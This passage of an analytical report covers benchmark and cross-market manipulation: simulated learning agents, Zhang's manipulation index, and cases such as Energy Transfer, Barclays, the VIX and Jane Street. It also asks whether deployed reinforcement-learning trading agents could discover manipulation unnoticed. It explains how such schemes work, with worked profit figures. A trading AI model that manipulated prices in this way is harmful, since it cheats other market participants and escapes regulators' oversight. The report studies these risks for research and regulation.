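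A learning agent did better than these traders, but not by enough to show reliable skill. It traded alone against the recorded orders of one day in 2019, and was tested 480 times on a part of that day later than its training period. Its median profit was $357, but its average was only 42 cents because the bad results were as large as the good ones. The agent could only choose how much to buy or sell, and Byrd did not test whether it manipulated the price.

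Recorded orders can't react to an agent's trades, which is a serious drawback for studying manipulation. Suppose the best offer in the recording is 101, and the agent buys everything up to 103. The next recorded seller asked for 101, so the replay adds an offer at 101 and the price drops back. A real seller who saw the price at 103 would probably have asked for more. The drawback is even more serious for spoofing, because a false order can't change decisions that people made years ago. The Nasdaq test of spoofing described earlier had a similar limitation.

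A replay alone can't show whether an agent would mislead anyone. Byrd's simulator lets researchers add traders who respond to the current order book, including the agent's orders. These traders might follow a price that the agent has pushed up or treat a false order as genuine. But the result then depends on how many of them the researchers add and how easily they are misled. The ones Byrd tried also lose money on average, so a real firm would be unlikely to use their strategies for long.

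Researchers could use measurements like Cho's to choose the added traders less arbitrarily. They could place test orders in the replayed market and adjust the mix of traders until the price moves about as far, and recovers about as fast, as it does after similar orders in the real market. They would have to do this before training the agent, to avoid choosing traders because the agent could beat them.

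### Has anyone repeated the benchmark experiment?

No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of either the programmed or the learned version of the benchmark experiment. The learning experiment isn't an independent reproduction of the 2019 study, because Shearer and Rauterberg worked on both. Ratliff-Crain reports that simulated markets are rarely replicated independently, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission considers existing market simulations too immature to guide its policymaking.

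The market in which the benchmark manipulator trades has some indirect support. Ratliff-Crain rebuilt a related Michigan model, published by Wah and Wellman in 2016, from its written description. The model has the same kind of fundamental and zero-intelligence traders as the benchmark market. Wah and Wellman used it to study what happens when trading is split between two exchanges and slow traders see outdated prices. In some versions, a fast arbitrageur profits from price differences between the exchanges.

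The table compares the ordinary traders' average total surplus in one of the three environments. The third column comes from Ratliff-Crain's own program, and the fourth from code that the Michigan group released for a later study. For the last column, he changed one trading rule in his program to match the released code.

| Market | Published | Rebuilt | Released code | Rebuilt, with the code's rule |
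|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 12,290 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no delay | 11,807 | 11,647 | 14,019 | 11,849 |
| Two exchanges, delay of 100 steps | 10,373 | 12,353 | 11,494 | 10,165 |
| The same, with an arbitrageur | 5,919 | 11,087 | 10,321 | 4,886 |

With one exchange, the rebuilt model matched the published averages in all three environments, within the variation expected from chance. This is encouraging for the benchmark study, which also has one exchange. Ratliff-Crain also ran the code released with a later study, whose single-exchange model was the basis for Shearer and colleagues' market. He matched seven of the eight results he checked. None of these tests included a benchmark or a manipulator.

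The results for two exchanges were much less reassuring. Much of the difference came from the rule for accepting a waiting offer. In Ratliff-Crain's first version, a trader who finds a good enough offer bids the price of that offer. In the released code, the trader bids the full amount the unit is worth to it. This makes no difference with one exchange, because the trade takes place at the price of the waiting offer either way. With two exchanges, outdated information can send the order to the wrong one, where the trader may pay that full amount and gain nothing.

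That detail changes some of the model's main conclusions. Wah and Wellman reported that splitting the market had mixed effects, but under Ratliff-Crain's first version of the rule, it made traders better off in most settings. He also found an apparent error in the released code, which routes every sale as if it were a purchase. Adding the same error to his program generally made its results match the published figures less closely.

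The ambiguity over this rule casts little doubt on the benchmark market because that market has only one exchange. It would matter more in an experiment on cross-market manipulation with two order books, especially one built from the same components. Researchers would need to test both versions of the rule before attributing a result to manipulation.

Anyone who tries to repeat the learning experiment will also need a careful way to compare results. Ratliff-Crain first tried an ordinary statistical test that treats the published average as exact. He checked it on batches of results from his own program that differed only in their random numbers. The test should have found a false difference in about 5% of comparisons, but it found one in 17% to 49%, depending on the setting. A method that allowed for the uncertainty in both averages reduced the rate to between 5% and 8%. A fair comparison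 of learning agents would also need many trained agents from each program, because two training runs with identical settings can produce different policies.

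## Do real markets offer the same opportunities, and have deployed agents used them?

Some traders in real markets hold positions large enough to make moving a benchmark worthwhile, and regulators have fined firms for this kind of manipulation. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a learning agent that discovered such a scheme by itself in live trading.

### Are outside positions large enough?

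The break-even rule requires a benchmark-linked position larger than the total volume traded behind the benchmark. This condition is easy to meet at the Houston Ship Channel, a trading point for natural gas in Texas. Zhang estimates that the benchmark price there reflects trades of at most about 1.4 million units over five days, where a unit is one million British thermal units. For many delivery months, the futures that settle on this price cover more than 75 million units. Anyone who holds 2% of those futures has a position larger than all the trade behind the benchmark.

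Zhang gives the example of a trader who holds futures on 10 million units of gas when the price is $3. She buys 2 million units of actual gas, which pushes the benchmark up to $5, and gains $20 million on her futures. Even if she pays $5 for all the gas and later sells it for $3, she loses only $4 million on it. Her profit is smaller if other buyers still pay $3 for their 1.4 million units. The VWAP then rises to about $4.18, and she ends up about $7.8 million ahead. In that case, she would break even with futures on 3.4 million units.

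She also needs somewhere to put the gas. A company with storage tanks can buy a lot of unwanted gas before more of it becomes a burden, while a hedge fund usually can't. Zhang therefore expects manipulators to be commercial users of a commodity more often than purely financial traders. He measures a trader's ability to absorb unwanted purchases by its capacity share. If a small fall in price would lead the whole market to buy 100 more units, and one trader would buy 18 of them, that trader's capacity share is 0.18.

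In his model, such a trader buys roughly 0.18 extra units for every unit of its contract position. As in the small-distortion argument, there is no minimum position below which the incentive disappears. From this result, he builds a measure of how easily traders could manipulate a whole market:

manipulation index = contract volume × largest capacity share / volume of trade behind the benchmark

Under his assumptions, the square of the index is a rough upper limit on the share of the benchmark's variance that manipulation causes. His rule of thumb, according to an article from the Chicago Booth business school, is that a market may be vulnerable if the index is above 0.7. At that level, manipulation could account for up to about half the variance.

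The table applies the formula to figures from Zhang's 2018 paper. The capacity shares are his estimates for natural gas, livestock and oil in general, so the results are approximate.

| Benchmark | Contracts for one delivery month | Trade behind the benchmark | Largest capacity share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston gas | 75 million units | 1.4 million units | 0.18 | 9.6 |
| Feeder cattle | 500 million pounds | 10–20 million pounds | 0.08 | 2–4 |
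| Brent oil | 200 million barrels | 75 million barrels | 0.14 | 0.4 |

Chicago Booth reports that Zhang's own calculations raised concern about Houston gas but little about cattle, Brent oil or gold. The rough figure for cattle is probably too high because it counts every outstanding contract. Many holders close their positions before settlement, and contracts held by people who never trade cattle don't affect the benchmark. The Houston figure also counts every outstanding contract, but more than 90% of them would have to be excluded to bring it below 0.7.

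Even traders with large positions may distort a price only slightly, as Zhang's study of the London gold auction shows. He asked what would happen if the popular COMEX gold futures settled on the auction price. He assumed that each bidder typically held contracts on about 150,000 ounces, close to the entire auction's average volume of about 168,000. Manipulation would have added variance equal to only 4% to 15% of the normal variance in gold prices from one auction to the next. Bidders were willing to sell much more gold for a slightly higher price, so moving the price far would have been expensive.

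Real markets also contain many traders with an incentive to manipulate. In the 2021 version of his paper, Zhang finds that these traders can all end up worse off, because each faces the extra risk that the others' manipulation creates. The Michigan simulation has only one manipulator, so it could not produce this result.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In each of these cases, someone allegedly traded in one market to gain in another.

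| Case | Where the price moved | Where the gain arose | Official outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Transfer | Physical gas in Houston | Swaps on the Houston gas index | $10 million fine |
| Barclays | London gold auction | An option sold to a customer | $43.9 million fine |
| Currency benchmarks | Currency trading | Orders and contracts at the benchmark rate | Fines of over $10 billion across several banks |
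| VIX | S&P 500 options | VIX futures and options | Investigation still open in late 2018 |
| Jane Street | Indian bank stocks and futures | Index options | Interim order, with no final finding |

Energy Transfer's case most closely resembles the Michigan experiment. As Zhang recounts, the company and three subsidiaries entered into swaps linked to the Houston index in 2005, then sold large quantities of gas to push the price down. This is the strategy of a manipulator with a negative ψ. Houston is also the benchmark that Zhang later identified as vulnerable using his own index.

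Barclays had a different kind of incentive. It stood to pay $3.9 million to a customer whose option depended on the gold benchmark. If such a payment depends on whether the price finishes above a fixed level, a few cents can decide whether the whole amount is owed. As with the call option discussed earlier, a learning agent would find this incentive harder to discover than a gain that changes gradually with the price.

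The currency cases involved much larger sums. A dealer that trades currency while a benchmark such as the 4pm London fixing is being set can gain on client orders and contracts that use the benchmark rate. The obvious defence is that the dealer had to trade then to fill its clients' orders, like the dealer in the earlier example who bought ten units at 105. Zhang notes that regulators have relied largely on messages in which traders discussed moving prices. These messages also show that people planned the trades.

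### Unusual trading behind the VIX

The VIX is an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be. To settle contracts, the Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates it from S&P 500 option prices in an opening auction. A VIX future pays $1,000 for each point of the index, so a trader with 10,000 contracts gains $10 million if the index rises by one point. According to Zhang, more than 200,000 contracts were often outstanding in 2017 and 2018, representing over $3 billion of exposure.

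The VIX calculation gives substantial weight to options that would pay only after a very large move in share prices. Few people normally trade these options, so a modest order can change their prices considerably. Griffin and Shams (2018), whose study Zhang summarises, found that trading in them jumped on VIX settlement days, roughly in proportion to each option's weight in the index. Somebody trying to move the VIX efficiently would be expected to trade this way.

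An investor who wants to keep a similar exposure when a VIX contract expires would also be expected to trade this way, since buying the options in the same proportions would provide it. Zhang distinguishes this practice, called rolling over, from manipulation, because an investor might do it even if their trades had no effect on prices. The trading pattern is therefore suspicious but doesn't establish a motive.

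His model does suggest that the opportunity was large. He estimates that manipulation could add about 22 times as much variance to the settlement value as real changes in volatility do. Weighting the option prices differently would reduce the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140 while keeping about 69% of the index's sensitivity to real changes.

### The dispute over Jane Street

On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred four companies belonging to Jane Street, a US trading firm, from the Indian market. SEBI's interim order, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), alleges that the group used stocks and futures to influence the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank stocks, and profit from index options. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025)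 counts 18 days at issue between January 2023 and March 2025, all of them option expiry days. Jane Street is contesting the allegations.

The order includes figures for 17 January 2024, one of the days when SEBI says it saw apparent manipulation. A crore is ten million. Options turnover is given as the amount of stock that would have the same exposure to a small price change.

| Market | Turnover (₹ crore) | Traders |
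|---|---|---|
| The 12 bank stocks | 29,225 | 4,675 in all three of the largest stocks |
| Futures on those stocks | 43,589 | Not given |
| Bank Nifty futures | 32,607 | 26,593 |
| Bank Nifty options | 10,317,127 | 1,615,011 |

Turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the stocks. This resembles the earlier two-market example, in which manipulation was most profitable when a deep market followed the price of a thin one. If price impact were inversely proportional to turnover, the condition for profit in that example would hold whenever more than about 8% of a price rise in the stocks carried over to the options. Turnover is a poor measure of how easily a price moves, because the same traders may buy and sell repeatedly, but the imbalance here is very large.

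SEBI describes two ways to exploit it. In the first, which it calls "Extended Marking The Close", a trader holds options until they expire and pushes the index in a favourable direction near the end of trading. This works much like the Michigan experiment, since the trader already has a position that depends on the final price.

In the second, the trader moves the index during the day to get better prices on the options. For example, a firm could buy bank stocks until the index rises, then buy put options, which pay if the index falls. The puts are cheap because other traders see a rising market. The firm then sells the stocks, and the index drops. SEBI argues that many people who trade the options follow the index without trading the stocks, which would make them easy to mislead. No simulation described so far tested this combination, though the speculators who profited from trend-followers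 used a similar strategy.

This method is also harder to distinguish from hedging. While the firm is building its position, it owns both stocks and options that pay if those stocks fall, which could be a sensible way to limit risk. The relative size of the two holdings is more informative than their direction, because a manipulator would want an options position much larger than its stock purchases, while a hedger would keep the two roughly balanced.

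### What the profits do and don't prove

From January 2023 to March 2025, the group made ₹43,289 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on stocks, stock futures and index futures, according to the order. Manipulation could produce these results, but so could honest hedging, because a good hedge loses money when the position it protects makes money. SEBI says that profits don't prove illegality and that it bases its findings on the trading patterns. It puts the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore ($570 million at the time, according to Fortune, 2025), about 13% of the group's total profit.

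Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer argued that the bank stocks rose when the firm was selling them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also told the tribunal that earlier reviews by SEBI and the exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

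If the lawyer's argument is correct, the firm's trades did not control the price, but they could still have affected it. A stock that rose from 100 to 102 while the firm was selling might otherwise have reached 103. Researchers can test this in a simulation by rerunning the same day without the sales, but in a real market a regulator has to estimate what would have happened, and that estimate is open to dispute.

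Jane Street asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more trading records. SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material to answer the allegations and should explain its trades, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). The tribunal heard the request and, on 21 October 2026, postponed its decision. SEBI described the case as still at the investigative stage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

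The trading ban ended after Jane Street placed the ₹4,843 crore in escrow, but Deccan Chronicle reported in early October that the firm had not resumed trading in India. SEBI has told exchanges to monitor the firm's positions until the investigation ends, according to a later disclosure from the National Stock Exchange of India.

SEBI has since made a similar allegation on a smaller scale, accusing two related entities of distorting prices with alternating futures trades and profiting on options (The New Indian Express, *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation*, 2026). The alleged targets were smaller, less liquid stocks, whose prices are easier to move than a major index.

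There is also some statistical evidence beyond individual cases. *An empirical investigation of large trader market manipulation in derivatives markets* (2018) found that large traders earned unusually high returns from options and futures. The pattern was consistent with manipulation across the two markets but not within the futures market alone. This fits the theory, since a trader who can profit in a second market doesn't need a profitable round trip in the first. High returns could also come from skill or better information, so the study is weaker evidence of manipulation than a record of the trades and the reasons for them.

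### Did people or programs find these strategies?

These cases show that the opportunity exists, but none is known to involve a strategy that a machine discovered. In the cases that rest on traders' messages, people clearly understood what they were doing, and they did not need reinforcement learning to work out that selling gas lowers its price.

Jane Street's case is less clear, because the firm relies heavily on algorithms. SEBI began its inquiry after press reports of a US lawsuit in which the firm alleged unauthorised use of its proprietary strategies in Indian options. If people could take a strategy to another firm, they must have understood it reasonably well. But the disputed strategy may not be the trading that SEBI objects to, and people can also understand a strategy that a program found first. Either way, an algorithm that carries out a known strategy is closer to the programmed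 manipulator in the 2019 Michigan study than to the learning agent that replaced it.

Zhang proposes that regulators ask whether the trades could have been profitable for a trader with no contract position. This test applies whether a person or an algorithm chose the trades. It is the real-world counterpart of setting ψ to zero, and it avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent. He adds that a contract position much larger than a trader needs for hedging may be a warning sign. Applying the test to a person still requires judgement, because nobody can rerun that person's decisions without the position.

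### What firms reveal about learning agents

Trading firms experiment with reinforcement learning. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes an agent that receives predictions of price changes and decides when to trade towards a target holding. It learned in a simulator that the firm's interns built from historical market data, where it earned more than a hand-written rule. The article does not mention use in live trading.

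Soft actor-critic, one of the methods the interns tried, tended to learn erratic policies, in which a slight change in the market caused a large change in the agent's trades. They attribute this to overfitting, or learning accidental features of the training data. A second method, proximal policy optimisation, was more stable, and adding a memory of earlier observations improved it further. These difficulties suggest that training a useful agent takes considerable work even for a simple task.

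The design would also prevent several kinds of manipulation. The agent can only buy or only sell a given stock on a given day, so it can't complete a round trip. The description of its task, which is to trade profitably towards the target, doesn't mention a position in another market.

But an agent that can only buy could still learn to push up a benchmark if its reward included the value of the firm's benchmark-linked contracts and the simulator included price impact.

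### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

Market data don't show who uses which algorithms, as Goldstein notes, so outsiders can't count the learning agents in a market or compare their trades with those of other participants. Firms have commercial reasons to keep profitable strategies secret, and a firm that discovered its agent was manipulating a market would also have legal reasons.

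The Jane Street figures also show that an investigator who looks at one company at a time can easily miss a strategy that spans two markets. The group's Singapore company made 73% of the profit on index options, while a separate Indian company, JSI Investments, took nearly all the losses on the stocks themselves. A review of share trading alone would have found a company that lost ₹287 crore rather than a group that made ₹36,502 crore. SEBI initially linked the companies through the internet domain they had given when opening their trading accounts, then examined their trades as a group.

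Even this inquiry started with press reports, more than a year after the first trading days it covers. Surveillance teams that monitor each market separately would be even less likely to notice a small distortion, such as a buyer who regularly bids a quarter of a point too much.

Suppose outsiders learn about only 5% of the cases in which a deployed agent discovers manipulation. If agents at ten firms had each discovered it independently, there would be a 60% chance that no case had become public. The 5% is invented, but any low figure would leave a substantial chance of this.

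A case could also become public without anyone recognising the agent's part in it. Order records show what a firm traded, but not whether a person wrote the trading rule or a program learned it. To find out, an investigator would need to know that a learning agent was involved and then obtain its reward, its training data and earlier versions of its policy.

Such discoveries may also be rare, because an agent's reward has to depend on the outside position and the agent has to learn from a market that responds to its trades. The agent that Hudson River Trading describes does not appear to meet the first condition, and many agents that learn from recorded prices would not meet the second.
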